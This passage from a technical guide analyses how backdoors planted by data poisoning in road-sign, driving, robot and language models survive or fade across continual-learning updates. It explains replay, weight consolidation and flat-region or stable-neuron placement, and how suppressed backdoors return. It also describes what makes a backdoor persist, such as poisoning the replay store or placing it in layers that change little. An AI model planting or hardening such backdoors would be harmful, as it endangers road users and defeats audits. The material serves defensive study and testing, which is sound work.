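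The guarantee against attacks of limited duration is weaker if each classifier learns from several months of data, because the same attack can then affect more classifiers. A three-month attack can affect three classifiers when each learns from one month, but five when each learns from three. On the news headlines, a vote among 24 one-month classifiers gave guarantees for a sizeable share of test examples against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months, no matter how many headlines were poisoned. Nobody has shown that the same periods would be realistic for road images.

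The method needs reliable dates, so an attacker may choose when to submit an image but must not be able to backdate it. A company should therefore record when it received each image instead of trusting the car's clock. An attacker also must not be able to change the labels on June's images in January. Training must again be deterministic, and each classifier may learn only from its own months. The sign model doesn't meet the last condition because its January version continues from June's weights. Mixing in old images to prevent forgetting would also violate that condition, unless the analyst counted their months as part of the classifier's data.

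Even a valid guarantee ensures only that poisoning won't change an answer. The answer can still be wrong, for instance if most of the 24 classifiers were trained on data from months without snow.

Neither time limit covers an attacker who never stops. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case, including attackers who watch the model learn and adapt their poison. It assumes that each new example has a fixed probability of being poisoned and calculates an upper bound on the attacker's average long-run success. For example, suppose a running average of sensor readings should be zero. If one reading in a hundred comes from an attacker who can report at most 10, the attacker can raise the long-run average to at most about 0.1, however they time the reports.

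Bose and colleagues worked out such limits for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, both of which are much simpler than a driving network. Their result also assumes that the clean data comes from one unchanging distribution. That assumption fails when the first snow arrives, even if the attacker does nothing new.

### Assumptions to check in an existing analysis

| Conclusion in the June report | Hidden assumption | What breaks it | What could replace it |
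|---|---|---|---|
| None of the tested stickers misleads the model. | The cars still use the tested weights and stored averages. | Any update or recalibration | The same tests on the new version, plus a fresh search for stickers |
| The result is stable across five seeds. | Future training data will resemble the data in those runs. | New weather, regions or cameras | Runs on several datasets, with at least two seeds for each |
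| Repeated training shows that the supplier followed instructions. | The starting checkpoint and supplied data were clean. | An older backdoor or poisoned images | An audit of each update, with separate checks of the checkpoint and data |
| The scanner found no backdoor. | A backdoor would work almost every time. | A clean update that weakens the backdoor without removing it | Comparison with clean and deliberately backdoored models after the same updates |
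| Twenty added or removed images cannot change this answer. | The training set is fixed, and each voter learns only from its own group. | New images or fine-tuning from a shared model | A new vote count after separate training on the new set |
| Poisoned labels can raise the steering error only to a stated limit. | The starting weights, data order and training settings are fixed. | A different checkpoint, order or learning rate | A new calculation for each update, allowing for uncertainty in the starting weights |
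| An attack that began in the last six months cannot change this answer. | Dates are reliable, and each voter learns only from its own months. | Continued fine-tuning, undated old images or changed labels | Separately trained monthly models and protected records of when images and labels arrived |
| A constant trickle of poison can do only limited harm. | The share of poison and the clean data distribution stay the same. | A larger attack or data drift | Limits recalculated for a range of plausible conditions, where the model is simple enough |

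## Estimating how long an implanted behaviour lasts

Suppose an attacker poisoned the June training images so that the sign model reads a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. In January, the engineers train the model further on images of snowy signs without stickers. This further training may remove the backdoor, weaken it or barely affect it. Researchers have seen all three outcomes, and the differences between their experiments help an analyst judge which is likely for a particular fleet.

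### Why clean training can erase a backdoor

In January, the loss function only compares the model's predictions with the labels for snowy signs. None of the images show the sticker, so the loss doesn't depend on whether the model would still respond to one. If learning about snow changes the weights that produce this response, nothing in the new data will restore them.

Being free to move doesn't mean that the weights will move. If a weight matters only when a sticker is present, clean images give the training algorithm no reason to change it. Clean training mostly affects a backdoor through weights that the trigger response shares with ordinary sign recognition. Many training algorithms also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly. In its simplest form, each training step multiplies a weight by

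1 − ηλ

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and λ is the strength of the decay. With η at 0.01 and λ at 0.0005, a weight that clean images never use keeps 99.5 per cent of its value after 1,000 steps. With η at 0.5 it keeps 78 per cent. At low learning rates, weight decay alone would therefore take a very long time to erase a backdoor.

A backdoor can also survive retraining if the weights that produce it stay frozen. When Gu and colleagues moved their backdoored network from American to Swedish signs, they retrained only its last three layers. The earlier layers still contained neurons that responded only to the trigger, including on Swedish signs. The network correctly classified 74.9 per cent of signs without the trigger but only 61.6 per cent of signs with it, a difference of 13.3 points. A network without a backdoor lost 2.5 points when the trigger was present,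 so the backdoor accounts for about 10.8 points.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on how the attacker made it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compares three kinds of backdoor in German road sign models that a user then fine-tuned on Belgian signs. A backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly. One made by editing the weights directly vanished after one epoch (one pass through the training data). One built into the network's design remained after many epochs, because it doesn't depend on the weights that fine-tuning changes.

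### Survivability and a theorem about it

Li and colleagues, who ran the scanner tests described earlier, made the first systematic measurement of how long backdoors last in models that keep changing (released in 2022, revised in 2023). They assume an attacker who can poison part of the training data once, either before release or during the first update, and who knows nothing about the model's weights or design.

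Their measure of survivability counts the clean updates over which the attack success rate stays above a threshold, γ. Suppose the rate is 99 per cent at release and then 80, 60 and 40 per cent after three successive clean updates. Survivability is two if γ is 0.5 and at least three if γ is 0.3.

Li and colleagues set the threshold γ at 0.5 and followed each backdoor for 14 updates, so a result of 14 means "14 or more". A result of zero means only that the first update reduced the backdoor's success rate to 50 per cent or less. A car that still misread two in five marked stop signs would therefore count as free of its backdoor, so an analyst of a driving model needs a much lower threshold.

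The researchers also proved a theorem about how many training steps on clean data are enough to remove a backdoor:

αγₚ / (ε(ασₚ + (1 − α)σ_b))

- α is the share of the original training data that the attacker poisoned.
- γₚ is an upper limit on how sharply the loss on poisoned examples curves as the weights change.
- σₚ and σ_b are lower limits on the curvature of the loss on poisoned and on clean examples.
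- ε is how close the weights must come to the best weights for clean data.

If γₚ = 10, σₚ = σ_b = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 0.1 × 10 / (0.01 × 1) = 100 steps for 10 per cent poisoning and 10 steps for 1 per cent. The learning rate at step *t* is 1/(σ_b*t*), so it starts large and shrinks. Li and colleagues show that this schedule approaches the clean weights fastest.

The theorem applies only to a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Clean training then always leads to the same weights, wherever it starts. A neural network's loss has many low points, and the backdoor may still work at some of them. If the June model already handles clean images well, it may be at one of these points, where training on clean data changes the weights very little. The theorem also assumes that the clean images come from the original distribution, so it doesn't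 cover a change from sunny roads to snow.

The proof also requires the poisoned weights to start farther from the clean optimum than γ_b²/σ_b², where γ_b is the upper limit on the curvature of the clean loss. This ratio is never below 1, but the formula implies a starting distance of at most 1 in the example with 10 per cent poisoning and at most 0.1 with 1 per cent, so neither case meets the condition. The example shows how the formula depends on the poisoned share, but an analyst should not treat 100 or 10 as a realistic number of steps.

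### Fifteen updates with drifting data

Li and colleagues trained one small neural network on half the training images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another on half of those from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They then updated each network 15 times. Before each update, they rotated the digits by another 4 degrees or shifted the hue of the photographs slightly, so that the data changed over time. Without updates, accuracy would have fallen from 99 to 46 per cent on the digits and from 92 to 74 per cent on the photographs.

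The experiments covered three attacks, whose triggers were a visible patch, a faint image blended into the picture, and a slight warping of the picture. The attacker normally poisoned 10 per cent of the data. Averaged over five initial models, the results showed all three backdoors fading gradually as the models were updated on clean data, while accuracy on images without a trigger stayed level.

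Larger drift made the backdoors fade faster. The researchers suggest that a model that has to learn more new features also forgets old ones sooner, including the backdoor. If so, switching from sunny to snowy images would be more likely to weaken the sticker backdoor than training on more sunny images.

A later paper, *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), tested backdoor removal with several kinds of clean data, including images with altered brightness, on datasets that included German traffic signs. Unfamiliar data sometimes removed a backdoor that familiar data had left in place. In other cases it made the results less predictable, and the attack success rate could even rise, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a change in weather has removed a backdoor. Unfamiliar data also reduced accuracy on ordinary images, especially with fine-tuning.

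Backdoors from the initial training usually outlasted those the attacker added during an update, probably because the full training run had spread them more widely through the network. More noticeable triggers also lasted longer. The slight warping, which was the hardest to see, had the lowest survivability. Poisoning two or five updates instead of one generally made a backdoor last longer once the poisoning stopped, though not always.

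The theorem's formula implies that a larger poisoned share should always take longer to remove, but the experiments contradicted this. Survivability first rose with the poisoned share, then fell, and eventually reached zero for every attack on both datasets. Investigators therefore can't assume that heavy poisoning will make a backdoor long-lived or that light poisoning will make it brief.

### Learning rates

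The learning rate had a much larger effect than the length of training. Raising the number of epochs per update from 5 to 20 slightly shortened survivability in most cases. Raising a constant learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 cut survivability to zero but also greatly reduced accuracy. Li and colleagues then tried a rate that, during each update, rises steadily from zero to 0.5 and falls back to zero.

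| Learning rate during updates | Effect on the backdoor | Accuracy on digits after 15 updates | Accuracy on photographs after 15 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.01 | Gradual fading | 99% | 92% |
| Constant 0.5 | Survivability of zero | 91% | 60% |
| Rising to 0.5, then falling | Usually a survivability of zero | 99% | 91% |

The large steps move the weights far enough to disrupt the trigger response, and the small steps at the end let the model settle on good answers for clean images. The schedule needs almost no extra computation, so a manufacturer could adopt it without knowing whether its model has a backdoor. However, Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the current, drifted images, so engineers would have to test separately whether large steps in January also erase what the sign model learned about sunny roads.

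Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, independently developed a similar method that repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. In one test with photographs, 100 epochs of conventional fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 94.5 to 22.1 per cent. Their method lowered it to 9.6 per cent within three epochs and kept accuracy at 93.6 per cent.

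The learning rate also affected whether a backdoor survived in a language model. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports that a backdoor still worked at least 99 per cent of the time after 25 epochs of clean training at rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003. At 0.0001, the success rate fell to 33 per cent without weight decay, 69 per cent with a little and zero with the most. Accuracy on clean inputs was 99 or 100 per cent throughout, so it couldn't be used to identify which models still had a working backdoor. Learning rates aren't directly comparable between different networks and training algorithms, so a manufacturer can't simply copy the value of 0.5.

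### Why other studies found fine-tuning unreliable

Li and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that fine-tuning is a poor defence against backdoors. Those studies treated fine-tuning as a single repair of a fixed model, whereas Li and colleagues studied a series of updates on changing data. Differences in the amount of poisoned data also explain some of the disagreement.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, fine-tuned image classifiers at several levels of poisoning. Fine-tuning worked well against three of the four attacks when at least 10 per cent of the data was poisoned, 10 per cent being the default in the survivability experiments, and against the fourth at 5 per cent. It failed at lower levels. At 0.5 and 1 per cent poisoning, the average success rate of the four attacks fell only from 90 to 74 per cent. For a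 simple visible patch at 1 per cent, it fell from 100 to 99.8 per cent.

The researchers looked at the network's internal signals to find out why. With heavy poisoning, triggered images formed a separate cluster, which fine-tuning could easily disconnect from the attacker's chosen class. With light poisoning, triggered images were mixed in with ordinary images of that class. This may also explain why survivability fell at high levels of poisoning. An outsider could probably poison only a small share of a fleet's images, so the results for light poisoning are more relevant to the sign model.

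Results from driving and robotics are less encouraging than those from the digits and small photographs. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) fine-tuned a backdoored lane-detection model on clean images at a learning rate of 0.0001. The attack success rate fell by 3.45 per cent after 25 epochs and by 7.41 per cent after 50.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, tested models that find and classify traffic signs in whole street scenes. After fine-tuning on 100 clean images, about 5 per cent of the training data, the median attack success rate was still 72 per cent. The models' median score on clean images rose by 5 per cent, so a manufacturer that checked only ordinary performance would have considered the update a success.

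These two studies show that a single clean update at an ordinary learning rate can leave a backdoor in a road model largely intact. They don't contradict the finding that backdoors fade over time, because neither study fine-tuned its model through a long series of seasonal updates. An attacker may also design a backdoor to resist fine-tuning, as *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) demonstrates.

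### Backdoors that return

A backdoor's success rate may rise again after a defence has brought it close to zero. Sha and colleagues used fine-tuning to lower one backdoor's success rate from 95.4 to 7.3 per cent, then trained the model on poisoned data again. The rate returned to 93.5 per cent within two epochs, while a model that had never had the backdoor needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. They could also easily restore the same backdoor after every other defence they tried.

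Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used much less retraining. They took models that various defences had apparently cleaned and trained them for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of them poisoned. Attack success rates recovered to averages of about 82 and 85 per cent for two of the best defences. Clean models given the same training did not acquire the backdoor, so the treated models must have kept some trace of it.

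The researchers looked for that trace by blending the weights of each treated model with those of its backdoored original. For most defences, the attack's success rate rose above 20 per cent in blends where the original made up more than half. The defences had moved the weights just far enough to stop the trigger from working. One model differed because the researchers had trained it on triggered images with correct labels. The attack's success rate on this model stayed low until the original made up more than 80 per cent of the blend, and retraining raised the average only from 1.3 to 2.2 per cent in one set of tests. This method requires the defender to know the trigger, which is rare. A substitute that estimates the trigger worked almost as well, with average success rates of about 4 to 5 per cent after retraining in most tests.

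An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Min and colleagues also found that small changes to triggered images, worked out by querying a treated model, could bring the backdoor back. These changes raised the attack's success rate by 66 percentage points on average but had little effect on clean models. An analyst who tests only the original sticker could therefore miss a related image that still works.

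More recent studies have found the same weakness in other settings. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, retrained models after three leading defences and saw attack success rates rise above 80 per cent in most cases. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), one epoch of training on five poisoned examples raised the success rate in a treated language model from zero to 100 per cent, while an untouched model stayed at zero. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore high success rates in models that process images and text, even after defences had deleted suspicious parts of the network.

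Zhu and colleagues treat backdoor removal as deliberate catastrophic forgetting. They show that for removal to be nearly complete, the training must act on the same features as the backdoor and leave those for ordinary recognition alone. Training on snowy traffic signs does almost the opposite, because it acts on ordinary recognition and affects the sticker response only where the two share features. This is a reason to expect a January update to suppress the backdoor without fully erasing it.

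Most of these tests followed deliberate attempts to remove the backdoor, and none followed 15 rounds of drift. Li and colleagues did not check whether their backdoors would return, so a survivability of zero in their experiments might mean that a backdoor was removed or only suppressed. The difference matters if an attacker can get even a few new poisoned images into a later update.

### Measuring survivability on a driving model

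None of these studies followed a backdoor through successive updates of a driving model, and an analyst who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how long a real backdoor lasts. Engineers can instead use the same kinds of models they use to check a scanner, some clean and some with a harmless test backdoor, and measure the attack success rate after every real update.

The test backdoors should cover the conditions that changed the results in earlier experiments. Some should come from the initial training and others from an update. They should include poisoned shares of 1 per cent or less and of 10 per cent, and both obvious and faint triggers. The copies must go through the manufacturer's actual training, with the same learning-rate schedule, weight decay, frozen layers and number of epochs. Survivability is measured in updates, so a result of five means five months for a fleet with monthly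 updates and five weeks for one with weekly updates. The result applies only if future updates bring similar amounts of data and drift.

When a model has to find signs as well as classify them, the analyst should record how often a backdoor makes it report the wrong sign and how often it makes it miss the sign, along with performance on unmarked signs. Dunnett and colleagues distinguish between these two kinds of backdoor. They also count how often the model still detects the marked sign correctly, because a model may stop reporting the attacker's class and still miss the stop sign. Their best general method reduced the median attack success rate on traffic signs to 3.7 per cent. One part of it cut wrong-sign attacks from 23.9 to 1.4 per cent but raised disappearances from 13.8 to 25.1 per cent.

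A backdoor's success rate can also fall because the whole model is getting worse. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), 5,000 steps of clean training lowered a backdoor's success rate in a robot-control model from 86.4 to 73.4 per cent, but the robot's success rate at normal tasks also fell, from 95.2 to 90.2 per cent. The same proportional loss would have lowered the backdoor's rate to about 82 per cent, so the model's general decline may account for roughly a third of the drop.

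The tests should use real objects as well as edited pictures. When Dunnett and colleagues used photographs of signs with physical triggers, attacks usually succeeded at least as often as with digitally added ones, but the repaired models' accuracy in recognising the signs varied more. Engineers should photograph marked signs at different distances and in the weather the fleet will meet. They also need many marked signs, since even 300 without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1 per cent.

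Finally, the engineers should test how easily the backdoor can be restored. Once an update has cut its success rate to nearly zero, they can retrain an isolated copy of the updated model and a model that never had the backdoor on the same few poisoned images. If the updated copy relearns the response in two epochs and the clean model takes seven, the update has suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

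## Checking whether protection against forgetting preserves a backdoor

Plain fine-tuning on winter images could make the cars worse at reading signs on sunny roads, so the manufacturer has good reason to protect the sign model against forgetting. But if the June model contains a backdoor, the same protection may preserve the backdoor. *Attack on Prompt*, a study of backdoors in continual learning, calls a model's ability to remember a "double-edged sword" for this reason. The risk depends on the kind of protection, so the analyst needs to know exactly how the engineers protected the model.

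### Replay

Replay is another name for rehearsal, in which engineers mix older images into the new training. If a share *r* of the training images comes from June, the loss becomes

*L* = (1 − *r*) *L*_January + *r* *L*_June

Suppose a change to the weights would lower the January loss by 0.10 and raise the June loss by 0.50. Without replay, training would push the weights towards this change. With *r* at 0.2, the change would raise the total loss by 0.02 (−0.08 + 0.10), so training would push the weights away from it.

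The stored images may include poisoned ones. If an attacker poisoned 1 per cent of the June images and the engineers kept 1,000 of them at random, the store would contain about ten poisoned images. The chance that it contained none would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026), which concerns anomaly detection in connected devices, warns that such a store retrains the backdoor at every update. The January update would then train the model on poisoned images even if every new winter image was clean.

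Replaying stored clean data can also help a backdoor survive. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) implanted a backdoor in a language model that classified texts as positive or negative, then trained the model on mathematics and programming. Without replay, its accuracy on the original task was 81 per cent and the attack success rate was 67 per cent. Mixing in clean examples of the original task raised these figures to 88 and 100 per cent. Freezing some of the weights gave 95 and 100 per cent, but the model then solved only 9.8 per cent of the programming problems, compared with 45.8 per cent without freezing.

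Clean examples can strengthen a backdoor if both depend on the weights in similar ways. Let *g*_c be the gradient of the loss on clean examples and *g*_b the gradient of the loss on triggered ones. A small training step of size ε on clean examples changes the backdoor's loss by about

−ε *g*_b · *g*_c

If the gradients point in similar directions, this number is negative and the step strengthens the backdoor. The cosine between the gradients was 0.60 for the backdoor that survived and 0.20 for an ordinary one. The formula predicts that the ordinary backdoor would also get slightly stronger, but its success rate fell from 100 to 70 per cent after clean training on the original task, so this can't be the whole explanation. The formula covers only one small step, and the researchers compared gradients only at the network's last layer.

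Replay did not preserve every backdoor. In another language model, the success rate of a backdoor made by a different method fell from 77 to 29 per cent. Poisoned examples also made up 40 per cent of the data used to implant these backdoors, probably far more than an outsider could get into a fleet's training data.

### Regularisation

Regularisation doesn't require old images during the new training. A well-known form is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

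*L*(*w*) = *L*_January(*w*) + (λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

- *L*_January(*w*) is the loss on the new images.
- *w*ᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, and *w*ᵢ\* is its value in the June model.
- *F*ᵢ is the weight's importance. Engineers estimate it by calculating how steeply the loss on each June example changes with that weight, squaring the result and averaging over the examples.
- λ is the strength of the whole penalty. If it is zero, the update is plain fine-tuning.

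Because the difference is squared, moving a weight twice as far costs four times as much.

Suppose two weights equal 1 in June, and the snowy images would pull each towards 0 with a loss of ½*w*². With λ at 1, each weight settles at *F*/(1 + *F*), where *F* is its importance. If the first has an importance of 9 and the second 0.25, the first falls only to 0.9 and the second falls to 0.2. A backdoor would lose little of its strength if it relied on the first weight, but most of it if it relied on the second.

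Poisoned images can also distort the importance values. Suppose that 1 per cent of the June images are poisoned and that each contributes a squared gradient of 100 for the second weight, while every other image contributes 0.25. The weight's importance rises to about 1.25, and the weight stays at 0.56 instead of falling to 0.2. The effect would be smaller if the June model already fitted the poisoned images very well, because their gradients would be close to zero.

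The analyst should also ask which weights are the reference. If the engineers keep June's weights as the reference, the first weight in the example stays at 0.9 however many times they repeat the January update. If they reset the reference after each update and keep the same importance values, that weight falls to 0.81 after two updates and 0.28 after twelve. A fixed reference may therefore preserve a June backdoor for much longer than one that is reset.

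*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) warns that regularisation may preserve malicious behaviour already present in the protected weights. In an experiment in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, researchers trained a backdoored classifier of small photographs further on clean images, with and without the EWC penalty. At a learning rate of 0.01, the attack success rate fell to 7 per cent without the penalty but only to 82 per cent with it. Accuracy was 90 per cent without the penalty and 85 per cent with it, so EWC protected the backdoor better than the ordinary skill. At lower learning rates, the backdoor kept a success rate of 100 per cent either way. The attacker in this experiment applied the penalty before release to harden the backdoor, but a manufacturer that used EWC in an honest update could preserve a backdoor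 by accident.

### Backdoors in stable parts of a network

Guo and colleagues ran the broadest test of backdoors under protection against forgetting, using six continual-learning methods. Four of them, including EWC, restrict changes to the network, for example by training it to reproduce its earlier predictions. The other two use replay, one with stored images and the other with generated ones.

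The researchers first tried three ordinary kinds of backdoor. In their example, a network that had mistaken a dog marked with a trigger for a cat recognised the dog again after learning two or three new tasks. Attention maps showed its focus shifting from the trigger to the dog's face. The measured success rates fell less than this example suggests. Under one of the regularisation methods, the three backdoors had average success rates of 73 to 75 per cent over five tasks, although those averages include the first task, when the backdoors had just been planted.

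Backdoors placed in stable parts of the network lasted much better. Guo and colleagues tested one type on every combination of the six methods, two network designs and three datasets. Its success rate was at least 90 per cent in 26 of the 36 combinations and never below 82 per cent. They also trained a network repeatedly with the backdoor either in stable neurons or in randomly chosen ones. The backdoor remained effective through all five tasks in the stable neurons, but began to fail at the second task in the random ones. This is good evidence that its location caused the difference.

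The important neurons' weights changed by 0.05 on average, against 0.36 for random neurons, which fits that explanation. But the standard deviation was 0.22, so some of the "stable" neurons must have changed considerably. Different tasks also relied on largely separate neurons, with at most 6.4 per cent overlap between any two tasks.

That separation may be weaker in the sign model. In the experiment, new tasks often brought new classes, such as birds and cats after aeroplanes and cars. A sunny stop sign and a snowy one belong to the same class, so the model probably uses many of the same neurons to recognise them, and winter training could disturb neurons that learning new objects would not. The most similar of the three datasets uses all ten digits in every task but rearranges their pixels each time, and success rates on it were still 85 to 93 per cent.

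Weight movement was a poor guide to whether the backdoor survived. In a small digit-reading network, total weight movement averaged 9.21 under replay and 5.46 under regularisation. Yet average attack success rates under the two kinds of protection differed by less than two percentage points for either network design in the main tests. However, the researchers had adapted the attack to each kind of protection, so this doesn't show that an unadapted backdoor would work equally well under both.

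All the image datasets were small by driving standards. They contained handwritten digits or tiny photographs and had five or ten tasks. The most realistic test used 200 camera pictures with an orange ball as the trigger, and the attack succeeded on 82 to 86 per cent of them.

The attack also requires considerable access. In one version, the attacker must tamper with the training code that the developer uses for every task. In the other, the attacker must control the training for one task but doesn't need to interfere with any training after that. Someone who can only put altered signs in front of the cars has neither kind of access. A supplier of pretrained weights or training software might have one of them, so the analyst should ask where the manufacturer got its weights and software.

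### New classes and flat regions

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that the neurons important to an earlier task do not stay stable in class-incremental learning, where each update adds classes and the model must choose among all the classes it has learned so far. An attack that depends on those neurons therefore lacks a stable basis.

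They also found that the models preserved earlier knowledge in "structurally invariant subspaces" of the shallow layers, the ones nearest the input. A subspace can survive even if individual neurons change. For example, two neurons that exchange roles still carry the same information together. A backdoor that relied on this shared structure kept a high success rate throughout the sequence of updates, while representative earlier attacks weakened substantially.

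An update that adds a new type of road sign would resemble this setting more than the sign model's January snow update does. A change of weather may disturb the shallow layers more than a new sign type would, since those were the layers it disturbed most in Kalb's road-scene network. Much of the performance that network lost was recoverable, so some structure in the shallow layers may survive a change of weather. Nobody appears to have tested whether a backdoor that relies on that structure would also survive.

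A backdoor can also survive if the model's weights are in a flat region, where the loss has low curvature, because later training can then move the weights without raising the backdoor's loss much. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) is based on this idea.

The researchers compared ordinary backdoors with backdoors in flat regions, using images that included German traffic signs and photographs from ten classes of everyday objects and animals. The table shows the results of fine-tuning four backdoored models on clean images at the same learning rate.

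| Images and type of backdoor | Accuracy before and after | Attack success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 96.6% → 97.2% | 100% → 3% |
| Traffic signs, flat region | 98.0% → 97.2% | 100% → 100% |
| Photographs, ordinary | 89.7% → 51.4% | 99% → 10% |
| Photographs, flat region | 88.7% → 77.0% | 100% → 70% |

After fine-tuning, the two traffic-sign models were equally accurate, but one had almost lost its backdoor and the other had kept it intact. With the photographs, the flat-region backdoor still worked most of the time even though the model had lost more than a tenth of its accuracy.

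These attacks also required the attacker to control the original training, and the clean images came from the same collection as the poisoned ones. The experiments therefore don't show whether a flat region would protect a backdoor when the data shifts from sun to snow.

### Tests on driving and robot models

There appears to be no published test that follows a backdoor through continual learning in a driving model. The closest driving experiment concerns a component that its developers freeze, the strictest possible protection against forgetting. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, June 2026) studied a video world model, a network that predicts how the road scene ahead will develop. A second network uses those predictions to choose the car's path. Shuai, Xie and Zeng gave the world model a backdoor that made an oncoming delivery rider vanish from its predictions.

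They then froze the world model and trained the path-choosing network on clean driving data only. In tests with the rider in view, the world model erased the rider in 92.5 per cent of cases, and in 90.3 per cent the path-choosing network chose to keep driving when it should have slowed or stopped. Both failures occurred in 86.2 per cent of cases. A manufacturer that updates only the later parts of its driving software could therefore leave a backdoor working in an earlier part.

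Robot-arm experiments suggest that some parts of a large model hardly change even when nobody freezes them. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. During ordinary fine-tuning, the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce the movements. After clean fine-tuning, backdoors in the slow-changing parts succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time on average on one set of simulated tasks, compared with 7.8 per cent for an ordinary backdoor. On a real robot arm, backdoors in the slow-changing parts succeeded 79.8 per cent of the time.

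These rates measure how much the trigger reduces the robot's success at its task, not whether the robot made one particular movement each time. The attacker also controlled the whole model before its release, but didn't need to add any special protection against forgetting. An analyst can look for similar parts in a driving model by calculating each layer's relative distance after several updates, and can check those parts first if they came from an outside supplier.

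Replay may become the most common protection for such models because it works so well. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) taught two large robot models a series of simulated tasks. On one set of tasks, plain sequential training lowered the two models' success on earlier tasks by an average of 70 and 75 percentage points. The losses were 61 and 77 points with EWC, and about zero with replay. Storing 2 per cent of the training data was enough to prevent most of the forgetting.

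Models trained on real data may forget more than these simulations suggest. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting after plain sequential training on recordings from real robots, worse than earlier work had reported in simulation. Neither study tested a backdoor. If driving models behave similarly, manufacturers will have a strong incentive to use replay, and the fairly small store of old images it uses could influence every later version.

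### Whether keeping the skill keeps the backdoor

One forum reply to the subliminal-learning scenario held that a network's core sub-networks, its lottery tickets, could hardly change without catastrophic forgetting. Extended to backdoors, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the core weights changed much, the model would lose its old skill.
2. Protection against forgetting keeps the old skill, so the core weights must have stayed nearly the same.
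3. The backdoor depends on the core weights, so it must have survived too.

There are settings in which this works. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, neurons that mattered to the first task changed little while the network learned others, and backdoors in those neurons survived. *BadGCL* (2026), which studies models that learn from networks of linked items, gives the argument a mathematical form. In simplified terms,

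backdoor loss ≤ original clean loss + allowed forgetting + gap

The gap covers how differently the model treats triggered and clean examples, along with the effect of later weight changes. If the clean loss was 0.10, forgetting adds at most 0.05, and the gap is 0.05, the backdoor's loss can't exceed 0.20, so the backdoor will probably still work. With a gap of 3, the bound would be too loose to tell us much. The attacker has to make the gap small in advance, so the result explains how a carefully made backdoor can benefit from protection against forgetting, but it doesn't show that every backdoor will.

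The first step of the argument often fails because a network can keep a skill while its weights change. Fine-tuning removed the ordinary traffic-sign backdoor in the table, while accuracy rose slightly. As the researchers blended more of the fine-tuned model's weights into the original's, the loss on clean images stayed level while the loss on triggered images rose. The model could therefore read signs equally well with weights that no longer carried the backdoor. In the class-incremental results, the models also kept earlier knowledge even though the neurons important to it did not stay stable.

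The third step can fail too, because a backdoor doesn't have to use the core weights. *ATAAT* (2026), a study of attacks on robot models, argues that a backdoor would survive clean fine-tuning if it were in weights that ordinary tasks leave dormant. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* gives nearly the opposite explanation, attributing its own backdoor's survival partly to weights shared with normal behaviour. Both explanations are plausible, since training may protect the weights that the model needs and leave unneeded ones unchanged. A backdoor is most likely to be removed when it relies on weights that the protection doesn't cover and the new training has to change.

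Even when a model loses the old skill, its core may not have changed beyond recovery. The large robot models that seemed to have forgotten earlier tasks regained them after a few steps of fine-tuning, so much of the underlying knowledge must have remained. A poor January score on sunny roads would therefore be weak evidence that a June backdoor had gone.

### Testing the protection itself

The manufacturer can measure how its protection affects a backdoor by adding a comparison to the survivability tests described earlier. Engineers would put the same harmless test backdoor in two copies of the June model, then apply the January update to one copy with the usual protection and to the other without it. Suppose the unprotected copy ends with 60 per cent accuracy on sunny signs and a 10 per cent attack success rate, and the protected copy ends with 95 per cent accuracy and an 80 per cent attack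 success rate. The protection is then preserving the backdoor along with the skill. If the attack success rate is 80 per cent in both copies, the backdoor would have survived without the protection, and changing the protection is unlikely to help.

Engineers should place some of the test backdoors in the parts of the network that change least, because ordinary ones may fade and give a falsely reassuring result. If the manufacturer uses replay, the engineers should run the test once with only clean images in the replay store and again with a few triggered images added. Comparing the results would show how much the backdoor's survival depends on poisoned images being in the store.

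Abandoning the protection would be a poor solution even if it preserves backdoors, because a car that forgets how to read signs in sunshine is dangerous even without an attacker. The manufacturer can instead take its replay images, and the images it uses to calculate importance values, from a collection that people have checked for suspicious objects and wrong labels. It should keep those images and values with the training records, so that an analyst who later learns of a trigger can search them for it. Using checked images removes one way of reinforcing a backdoor, but the language-model experiment shows that clean replay can also preserve one, so the engineers still need to test the updated model.

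## Testing models that switch between sub-networks

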